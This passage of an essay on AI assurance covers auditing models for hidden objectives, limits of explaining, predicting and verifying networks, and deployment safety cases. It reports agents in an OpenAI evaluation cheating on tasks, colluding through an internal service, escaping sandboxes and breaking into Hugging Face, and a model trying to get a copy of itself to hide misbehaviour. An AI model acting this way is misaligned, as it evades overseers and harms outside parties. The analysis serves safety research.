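Four teams are too few to measure how much access helps, especially since auditors vary in skill. A team also can't play the same game twice, because it knows the answer after the first time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gets around this by giving the model from the 2025 game to an AI investigator, which can start afresh any number of times. The investigator could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. A single investigation uncovered the hidden objective 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised the rate to 42%. The tools for examining internal activity and searching the training data were key to its success, and ordinary customers have neither. The researchers had used this game while developing the investigator, so it might do worse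 on a new one.

AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, extends the idea to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from documents that described it and others from conversations that demonstrated it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and an attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 attempts for every combination of model and tool, so they could vary the model and the tool separately.

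The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which had no access to internal activity, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI to write the beginnings of many texts, which the target model then continued outside the usual chat format. White-box tools did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training.

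More access can make an investigator worse. One of the white-box tools altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The investigator wasted effort on these false leads and succeeded only 22.3% of the time. In other cases it had enough access to get the right evidence but didn't know what to do with it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. A tool correctly picked out internal features related to competitive programming, but the investigator went on to ask generic questions about puzzles and coding.

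The model's training mattered as much as the investigator's tools. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, the best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A figure for how hard a hidden behaviour is to discover is therefore hard to interpret without a description of both the model and the investigator.

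These results probably don't carry over directly to other systems. The researchers implanted each behaviour with a small amount of specialised training, which may leave clearer traces than a tendency that develops during ordinary training. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also a fairly small model, and a stronger investigator might make better use of the white-box tools.

### AI-assisted observers

An AI assistant helps most with limits of length and memory. It can hold hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel or read more internal activity than a person could in a lifetime. It can't solve undecidable problems or guess a 256-bit secret, and it has white-box access only if the developer grants it. Humphreys considered the possibility that some science might be accessible to AI systems but not to people. Ratti's *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* examines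 Humphreys's claim that machine learning pushes human scientists out of the loop.

Whether people then have to trust the assistant depends on what it reports. In one of Anthropic's examples, the investigator suspected from a model's internal activity that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by asking it some questions. Anyone can repeat those questions, so it doesn't matter how the investigator formed its suspicion. The same is true of a formal proof that a kernel accepts, and in both cases the assistant removes a limit.

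A report that the assistant found nothing is much harder to check. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that her model has a hidden behaviour, and her assistant never raises a false alarm. If it catches 87% of hidden behaviours, a clean report reduces the probability to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.13}{0.1 \times 0.13 + 0.9} \approx 1.4\%.$$

If it catches only 22%, the probability is still about 8%, so she has learned very little. Success rates on AuditBench ranged from 22% to 87%, depending on the tool and the target's training. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of training best represents future frontier models, so the developer doesn't know which calculation applies to her.

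Automated explanations fall somewhere in between. AuditBench included an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's internal activity in words. With its help, the investigator discovered one model's hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 14 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. These descriptions are useful because they suggest questions to ask the model. If a description suggests no test, people have to trust the oracle, which is itself a neural network that they can't follow step by step. Schliesser describes a similar cycle in organisations, which adopt language models to help manage processes that nobody can survey and so create more such processes.

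The assistant might also fail for the same reason as the model it audits. A copy of that model used as the assistant could share the original's blind spots or help conceal its misbehaviour, as GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to do. An assistant from a different company would reduce this risk, though companies often train on similar text.

Alvarado argues in a dissertation that scientists need evidence about an instrument itself before they trust it, even if the mathematics behind it is sound. Auditing games can provide this evidence for AI assistants that audit other models. A developer can plant problems in some of the models her assistant audits and count how many it misses. This gives her its miss rate for the problems she thought to plant.

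## How the three properties relate

Predicting a system is different from explaining it. A developer who knows her assistant's miss rate can forecast roughly how many planted problems it will miss next month, even if she can't explain a single miss. Yampolskiy writes that unpredictability is related to unexplainability but not the same, though he doesn't set out the relation. The relation matters in practice because an auditor who has understood a hundred of a model's decisions may assume that she can foresee the next one, or that the model is safe.

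Testing these assumptions requires keeping the observer and the standard the same. If a developer can predict a model that her customer can't explain, this may show only that developers see more than customers. The observer here is an engineer with the system's code or weights and an ordinary computer. She can explain an output if she can give a true account of what led to it and follow that account herself. She can predict an output if she can state it before the system produces it. She can verify a property if she has a proof of it that a proof-checking kernel accepts.

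Each of these abilities might imply either of the other two, which makes six implications. All six fail in general.

### Where the implications fail

The logistic map is a rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into another:

$$x \mapsto 4x(1-x).$$

It turns 0.3 into 0.84, and 0.84 into 0.5376. The engineer can explain each value completely from the one before it. But suppose she knows the starting value only to within one part in ten billion. To see what happens to this error, write $x$ as $\sin^2(\pi\theta)$. Then

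$$4\sin^2(\pi\theta)\,\big(1-\sin^2(\pi\theta)\big) = \sin^2(2\pi\theta),$$

so each step doubles $\theta$, and with it any error in $\theta$. Since $2^{33}$ is about 8.6 billion, the error grows to the size of the whole range in about 33 steps. After that, her calculation tells her nothing about the next value.

She still knows that, in the long run, about 20% of the values from a typical starting point lie below 0.1. She can also prove that no value ever leaves the range from 0 to 1, because $4x(1-x) = 1-(1-2x)^2$. The example does depend on when she gets her information. She explains the fortieth value from the thirty-ninth, which she has seen by then, but she had to forecast it from her measurement of the first. She could not explain it from that measurement either.

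Someone who understands a program may still be unable to verify it. For example, a programmer can explain every line of a short program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and deletes all files if it finds one, but she can't prove that it will never delete them.

People can often predict what a system will do without being able to explain it. Suppose a lender's network has misjudged 3% of past applicants, and new applicants resemble the old ones. From this track record alone, we can predict that it will misjudge about 300 of the next 10,000 applicants, and almost certainly between 250 and 350. Yampolskiy's definition requires predicting specific decisions, not just a rate. An engineer with a copy of the network can predict each decision exactly by running the copy first, but she still won't know the reason for any of them.

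The copy doesn't let her verify much, because a program with a secret trigger could pass every trial she has time for.

Chess gives the clearest example of verification without prediction. In Yampolskiy's example, a program sacrifices its queen to force checkmate in 12 moves, and people can check the sacrifice without having foreseen it. The engineer needs a list that gives the program's answer to every legal reply. The opponent replies 11 times before the mate. If he has two legal moves each time, the list contains $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ lines of play, which a short script can check almost instantly. If he has 30 each time, it contains about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ lines, far too many for her computer.

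Even a short list verifies only the move. The chess program might blunder in its next game.

### Mathematics that people can check but not follow

In mathematics, someone can verify a result without being able to explain it. The kernel of a proof assistant can check a proof equally well whether or not anyone understands the idea behind it.

OpenAI has produced many possible examples. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, that an unreleased model had largely written. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs by the repository's own count, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

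For the other 58%, readers have to rely on the written argument. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error. The error invalidated the central argument of one paper and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some of those without Lean proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

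Some of the papers are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. If such a paper has no Lean proof, people cannot yet explain or verify its result.

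The clearest case of verification without explanation is an earlier result from OpenAI. In September 2026 it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI's answer was no, and it published a Lean proof along with a paper. Mathematicians knew from the Lean proof that the argument was worth trying to follow. They were still trying in the autumn, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, which describes the AI companies' recent papers as "almost impenetrable to human minds".

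Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean proof doesn't show that the paper is right, because the two contain different arguments. In one lemma, the paper draws a conclusion about a function's first $m$ derivatives from information about $m+4$ derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs $m+5$, so it proves something weaker. They make no claim about whether the paper is wrong. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

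They also produced a small example on purpose by giving a chatbot a true statement, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$, with a wrong proof that factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. The correct factorisation is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When they asked the chatbot to write this proof in Lean, it silently corrected the mistake and returned a valid proof. Anyone who took the Lean proof as a check on the original argument would have concluded that it was sound.

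A result can combine a verified theorem with an unverified explanation. Neither explains why the model produced that result, which is a question about its weights.

| If the engineer can … | she may be unable to … | Counterexample | What would restore the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| explain | predict | The logistic map, more than about 33 steps ahead | The exact starting value |
| explain | verify | The program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture | A proof or refutation of the conjecture |
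| predict | explain | A network whose copy she can run first | An account of what made the difference |
| predict | verify | A program with a secret trigger | Time to run every possible input |
| verify | predict | A queen sacrifice that she didn't foresee | A specification that allows only one output |
| verify | explain | The Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem | A readable argument that matches the proof |

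### Scoring an explanation by what it predicts

Explanations often help people predict what a system will do, though they don't guarantee it, and researchers score explanations by how well they do this. If someone explains a loan refusal well, a listener should be able to work out whether a higher income would have changed the decision. This property is called simulatability, a term that *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) traces to a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. In forward simulation, the listener gets an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the listener also sees the output, then predicts what the system would do with an altered input. Counterfactual simulation is a better test because an explanation can't pass it just by giving away the original output.

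Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used it to test 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. In one task, a model read a description of a patient, judged whether he had heart disease and explained its judgement. Five other systems, the predictors, then guessed what the model would say about another patient from the same dataset who differed in at most two respects. They guessed once without the explanation and once with it.

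If the predictors are already right most of the time, an explanation has little room to help. The researchers therefore divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% has a normalised gain of $0.1/0.3$, or 33%, because it removes a third of the errors.

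Across 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations helped with every model. The normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%, and accuracy rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points. A model's explanation of its own answer helped more than an explanation by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

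But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, though anyone who believed its explanation would have expected it to let the car continue.

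A high simulatability score doesn't show that an explanation describes what happened inside the network. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation for one sum was that it had carried the 1. A listener who couldn't add would have learned from this a method that predicts the model's answers to other sums very well, but attribution graphs showed that the model had used a different method. Simulatability measures how useful an explanation is for prediction, so an investigator who wants to know the mechanism also needs other evidence.

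Conversely, information about a network's internal activity can fail to improve predictions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary use and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. For instance, Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 runs. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", although it didn't use them that way. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma 3 made the mistake in only 1 of 30 runs.

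Karvonen and colleagues then gave an AI predictor the transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Sometimes the predictor could also use one of three tools that turn internal activity into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved its predictions, which surprised the researchers because the same kinds of tools had helped investigators in auditing games. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and whatever the edit changed, but hardly ever indicated that one caused the other. One tool's outputs explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

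The predictor wasn't allowed to alter the model's activity, because it could then have nearly run the experiment itself. The result therefore doesn't apply to methods that do so, such as replacing the activity for Texas with activity for California. It shows that a person can have a lot of true information about a network's internals and still lack an explanation that helps her predict anything.

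### Explanations that shorten proofs

Explanations can also help with verification by letting a proof skip cases. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a task simple enough to analyse completely. A small network had to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 such networks, which were right 99.92% of the time on average, and tried 102 ways of proving a lower limit on each network's accuracy.

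The simplest way is to run the network on all $64^4$ (about 17 million) inputs. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network.

To find shorter proofs, they first worked out how the networks did the task. Each network's attention mechanism gives every number in the input a weight, which determines how much that number influences the output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplied its weight by about 3.4, so 42 got about $3.4^5$, or more than 450, times as much weight as 37. The network then copied the number with the most weight.

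This explanation lets a proof treat many inputs together. If a network gets certain simplified inputs right, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also get the related inputs with four different numbers right. Shorter proofs also replace parts of the network with simple approximations. Such a proof is valid only if it uses the worst possible value for everything it leaves out.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations (approximate) | Average guaranteed accuracy |
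|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Use simplified inputs | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation, with the best approximations | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Same, without one algebraic trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. But making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guarantee by 25 points, although the networks are no worse. Among proofs that relied on the same approximation, the guarantee was generally stronger for networks that the approximation described better. This suggests a way to grade explanations, which is to turn each one into a proof and check how short the proof is and how much it guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) discusses this approach.

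The main obstacle to larger networks is that worst-case errors build up. Suppose an explanation misses a little of what each layer does, so that it adds an error of up to $r$, and the next layer can magnify any error by up to $K$. The limit on the error after layer $l$ is then

$$e_l = K e_{l-1} + r.$$

With $r = 0.01$ and $K = 3$, the limit on the error is 0.01 after one layer, 0.04 after two and about 295 after ten. The real errors may stay tiny because they partly cancel, but a proof must include a reason why they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short reason that a person could understand.

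Later researchers have made some progress. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the method to networks trained on an algebra problem and found that a more complete explanation gave shorter proofs of stronger guarantees. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examined part of another well-studied network. Earlier researchers had described that part only by listing what it did with every input, which is accurate but no shorter than the part itself.

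In both studies of proofs, people had to devise the proof by hand for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to avoid this manual work with a crosscoder, a tool that describes a network's activity at many layers with one set of features. In principle, a single procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof about its network. The main experiments used a 33-million-weight model that writes simple stories. The method gave meaningful limits for some individual layers, but the errors for the whole model were so large that the proof guaranteed nothing.

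Another approach is to prove something about the explanation itself. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a leading network-verification tool to find circuits with guarantees that hold across a range of inputs, so its method is limited to networks small enough for that tool. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove that a mechanism found on one input also operates on similar inputs. The paper uses a network with 1,218 weights to demonstrate how such proofs could guide the removal of unneeded parts.

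### Finding and checking

The forced mate is much easier to check than to find. If the attacker has 35 legal moves on each turn and the defender has two, there are about $7 \times 10^{21}$ lines of play to search, compared with 2,048 to check. Good chess programs skip most of these lines, but finding the mate is still much harder than checking it.

Many problems are like this. Nobody knows how to factorise an arbitrary 600-digit number on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time, but if someone supplies the factors, anyone can multiply them and see. The factors are a certificate. A class of yes-or-no questions is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate $w$ that is not too long and a fast checking program $V$ that accepts it:

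$$\text{the answer to } x \text{ is yes} \iff \exists w:\ |w| \le p(|x|) \text{ and } V(x,w) = 1,$$

where $p$ is a polynomial. This is what would allow a weak verifier to check the work of a much stronger system. The Navier–Stokes result is a practical example, although the difference there was smaller. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to write it in Lean and verify it.

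Nobody has proved that finding solutions to problems in NP is harder than checking them, which is the question of whether P equals NP. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how slow any method for solving certain logic puzzles must be. If experts confirm the disproof, finding solutions could be easier than most of them thought, though it might still be much harder than checking them.

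The larger problem for safety is that it tends to be easier to certify that a system is unsafe than that it is safe. An input that makes an agent delete the backups is a short certificate that the agent is unsafe, and anyone can confirm it by running the agent on that input in a simulation. Showing that the agent has no such input means ruling out every possible input, and in general nobody knows a short certificate for that.

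Interactive proofs can sometimes help with claims of this kind. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls really were identical, she could only guess, and she would get 20 answers in a row right less than one time in a million. After 20 correct answers, he has verified with near certainty that the balls differ, although he still can't see how and has been given no explanation.

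In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other researchers' work, proved that a fast verifier can use random questions to check any claim that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if settling it would take an astronomically long time. This includes claims that a program behaves safely on every input of a certain length. But the system answering the questions has to do the hard computation. If it would have to try $10^{77}$ inputs to rule out a secret trigger in a program, it can't answer the verifier's questions either.

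Verification also requires an exact claim, and neither certificates nor clever questions can replace a missing specification. Even in mathematics, someone has to confirm that the formal statement of a theorem matches the intended question. Bastounis and colleagues prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, even harder than the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this result concerns the general case, so people can still translate a particular theorem correctly.

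A proof also helps only the people who can see it. OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved part of another famous problem, about Yang–Mills theory in physics. But the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times. Nobody else could check the result, even though checking it might have been easy.

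### Which links are logical

Some links between the three abilities are logical. If the engineer can predict a system's output for every possible input and check each output against the specification, she can verify the system, provided there are finitely many inputs and she has enough time. The longest proof about the number-comparing networks works this way, but this method would take far too long for a language model.

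Verification implies a limited kind of prediction. Someone who has proved that an agent will never delete the backups can predict that it won't, but may not be able to predict anything else it will do. It follows that someone who can't tell whether the agent will delete the backups can't have verified that it won't. How much a verifier can predict depends on how much of the system's behavior the specification fixes. The full specification of a sorting program allows only one output for each list, so anyone who has verified the program knows what it will return.

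An explanation guarantees prediction only if it is complete, meaning that it lists every step from an exactly known input. A person with enough time could then carry out the steps in advance. The explanations that people can use leave out most of this detail, so they usually allow prediction but don't guarantee it. Explanations also usually allow shorter proofs, but this depends on how well the explanation fits the network.

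Each of the three limits can occur without the other two, so there is no single cause whose removal would solve all three. The logistic map is unpredictable, even though the engineer can explain every step and prove that the values stay between 0 and 1. People could predict and verify the number-comparing networks by running every input before anyone had worked out how the networks operate. The engineer can explain the Goldbach program, and she can predict that it will delete nothing for decades because mathematicians have checked the conjecture up to $4 \times 10^{18}$, but she can't verify that it will never delete anything.

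In large neural networks, all three limits arise partly because nobody has a description of the network that is much simpler than its weights and still accurate for every input. Such a description would let people follow the network's decisions more easily, forecast them faster and prove more about them. But even a perfect description wouldn't show which emails an agent will receive tomorrow or define exactly what counts as a harmful reply.

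## What follows for the assurance of deployed models

Companies release language models even though nobody can foresee everything these models will do, explain all their decisions or prove them safe. Yampolskiy concludes that developers can at best build "Safer AI", not AI that is 100% safe, and that this is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake. Many engineers would accept the first conclusion but reject the second, because nobody has proved aircraft or nuclear reactors perfectly safe either.

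### From "not certain" to "not acceptable"

Yampolskiy's inference has roughly four steps:

1. Nobody can be certain that an advanced AI system is safe.
2. So no advanced AI system is 100% safe.
3. When humanity's survival is at stake, anything less than 100% safety is unacceptable.
4. So no AI system that could endanger humanity is acceptably safe.

Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program that deletes all files when it finds a counterexample is harmless, even though nobody can prove it. But this gap hardly matters for a release decision, because a developer can act only on what she knows. Yampolskiy therefore needs only the weaker claim that she will never know her system is 100% safe.

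Step 3 is more doubtful. Yampolskiy writes that for existential impacts "there is no such thing as partial safety". This is true of outcomes, since humanity either survives or doesn't, but the risk of extinction can be higher or lower. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-ten risk amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million risk to 8,000. Under a standard that treats both as unsafe, a developer gets no credit for reducing the risk from the first level to the second.

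His conclusion looks stronger if we consider many releases. If each release independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through 1,000 releases without one is only 37%. To keep the total risk at one in 1,000, each release would need a risk of about one in a million. Nobody can establish a risk that low by testing, because nobody can run trials of the catastrophe. So even someone who rejects step 3 as it stands may think that the risk of each release must be far lower than anyone can currently demonstrate.

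The argument also covers fewer systems than its conclusion suggests. Yampolskiy deliberately analyses the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves average and easy cases to future work. He expects that society won't tolerate mistakes by machines even if they make fewer than people do, but millions of people already use chatbots that make mistakes. Whether a bank should use a particular loan model depends on how often it errs and what an error costs, and his argument about superintelligence doesn't help estimate either.

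### Aircraft, reactors and models

Safety engineers routinely accept some risk. The requirement that aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours allows for occasional failures. AI companies have adopted similar language. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes their safety policies as protocols for keeping risks "at an acceptable level". Axadle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, as saying that he believes controlling AI agents is an engineering problem, and "If it's not an engineering problem, it's not solvable".

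Yampolskiy and the engineers therefore agree that some risk will remain. They disagree about whether anyone can show that it is small enough, which is easier to do for aircraft than for AI models for several reasons.

An aircraft manufacturer certifies a type, builds hundreds of nearly identical copies over decades and needs approval for significant changes. Language models change much faster. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within the month it had tested a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and decided not to release it. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the new model was less honest than the old one about what it had and hadn't done, went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. So a good record for GPT-6 Astra would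 have been poor evidence about its successor.

Engineers also know most of the ways an aircraft can fail, such as metal fatigue, icing and engine fires, and investigators add to the list after every accident. AI developers are still discovering basic kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees using a model trained for long-running tasks encountered new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access. Aviation learns from incidents in much the same way, but an airline can apply a lesson to the aircraft it already flies, while an AI developer has to hope the lesson carries over to the next model.

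Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so rare faults have many chances to appear. Popular models answer far more queries, but their wrong answers, unlike crashes, often go unnoticed. Even a long safety record can mislead when engineers change the design. Boeing added flight-control software to a new version of the 737 and let it rely on a single sensor at a time. Two crashes killed 346 people before regulators grounded the fleet. Decades of safe flights by earlier 737s had provided no evidence about the new software.

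Nuclear regulation also sorts facilities into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards, and AI has no equivalent. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, cites these categories and would have federal agencies draw up similar levels for AI models within six months and place independent examiners inside AI companies. The examiners would help whatever the levels were, but assigning a model to a level requires a way to measure how dangerous it is. Inspectors can weigh the uranium at a nuclear site, but METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted cheating.

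The most important difference between advanced agents and aircraft parts may be that agents can look for ways around safeguards. An airliner has several hydraulic systems because the failure of one rarely causes the others to fail. But an agent that gets past one safeguard can use what it has gained to get past the next, and can share what it learned with other agents.

### An evaluation that escaped its sandbox

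In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report describe how this isolation failed. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other in an internal service that supplied software packages, and some of them reached the internet through it. An internal team noticed both at around the same time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On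 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the package service and took the service offline.

OpenAI fixed the faults it had found and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The next day agents were back on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help with their tasks. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not flag suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July, and OpenAI connected that activity to the attack a day later.

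The agents' motives show why knowing a system's goal may not be enough to predict its actions. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. But some had read the evaluation's public code and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the days the agents spent continuing to attack Hugging Face could not have raised their scores. An observer would have needed to know about the agents' false belief as well as their goal to foresee this.

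Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and OpenAI states that the guardrails on its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how released models behave in ordinary use, but much better evidence about testing, because developers have to find out what a dangerous model can do before they know which safeguards it needs.

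Better monitoring alone wouldn't have been enough, since the alert on 27 June worked and people misjudged it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated independently and published 91 pages, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the June alert or the detection on 19 July, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of much of its response.

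### Limiting what an agent can do

A developer who can't foresee an agent's actions can still limit their consequences. She might give an office agent permission to read the company's backups but not change them, or require an employee to approve every payment over €500. These limits work even if she can't predict what the agent will try, as long as they are enforced.

Monitoring can limit the damage from actions that the agent does have permission to take. If an agent can delete at most $r$ files a minute, and someone or something stops it within $t$ minutes of the first wrong deletion, then it can delete at most

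$$r \times t$$

files. At 100 files a minute, an automatic stop after five minutes limits the loss to 500 files. If the alert waits 48 hours for someone to come back from the weekend, the limit is 288,000. A monitor therefore needs the authority to pause the agent by itself. OpenAI's agents had about eight days between their first intrusion into Hugging Face's systems and the alert on 19 July.

A developer can combine several limits so that one still works if another fails, but only if they don't all depend on the same thing. The package service at OpenAI turned out to give agents a place to meet, administrator credentials and a way onto the internet. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal uses of them that involve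 tools. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes so that it can find the holes first.

Yampolskiy's paper reports general agreement that such limits are at best temporary for a superintelligence, because a sufficiently capable system would eventually find a way around them. The events of July make this easier to believe. But a temporary limit may be enough for a model that a developer plans to replace in six months, provided she tests the limit against each new model before that model has an opportunity to get around it.

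These limits make agents less useful. Blocking an agent from sending emails prevents it from sending harmful ones, but also from answering customers. Most companies will therefore give agents some permissions whose consequences they can't fully limit.

### Track records instead of explanations

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain. They knew from experience that it usually worked and what its common side effects were. A company can likewise rely on a model whose decisions it can't explain if it has a good record of how those decisions turned out.

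Such a record is useful only if it includes the conditions under which it was collected. "The model is 99.7% accurate" is nearly worthless by itself. Suppose an insurer instead reports that, from March to June, one version of a model misclassified 12 of 4,000 randomly chosen claims, all in English, and that two employees checked every result. A reader can see that the figure doesn't cover claims in Polish, the version installed in July or mistakes that both employees would make. The insurer's record has to start again whenever the supplier updates the model, whereas the record for aspirin stays relevant because human physiology is roughly the same from year to year.

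The documents that developers publish with their models consist largely of such records. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on the model's resistance to users who try to get around its rules, its false statements, whether it obeys restrictions and how easily others can monitor its reasoning. One part tries to forecast misbehaviour by simulating the work that OpenAI's employees give its coding agent. Such test cases are closer to real use than invented ones, but they resemble the work of OpenAI's employees more than that of its customers. Outside organisations, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), contributed some of the alignment tests.

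A model's track record may show a bank that its loan model makes few mistakes, but it doesn't show a rejected applicant whether her rejection was one of them. She needs the reasons for the decision so that she can dispute any errors, such as a wrong income figure. Where people have a right to contest decisions, a company has to provide those reasons even if its model has an excellent record.

### A small safety case

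If nobody can prove a system safe, its developer can still argue that it is safe and let others challenge the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". Companies in safety-critical industries have long written them.

Consider an office agent that will carry out 12,000 tasks a year at one company. Its developer makes the following claim:

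> In the next year, there is less than a one-in-500 chance that the agent will cause the company to lose its backups permanently.

She argues that three things would all have to go wrong: the agent tries to delete the backups, the attempt gets past the permissions on its account, and the company can't restore the data from a second copy in another building. She has evidence about each, and uses the rule of three to turn that evidence into an upper limit.

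| What would have to go wrong | Evidence | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to delete the backups | No attempts in 3,000 simulated tasks | 1 task in 1,000, or 12 attempts a year |
| The attempt succeeds | Engineers tried 300 times from the agent's account and always failed | 1% of attempts |
| The second copy fails | All 300 test restorations worked | 1% of restorations |

Multiplying the limits gives

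$$12 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0012$$

permanent losses a year, or about one in 830 years. (Multiplying three 95% limits doesn't give an exact 95% limit, but it's close enough for an example.) The claim appears to hold.

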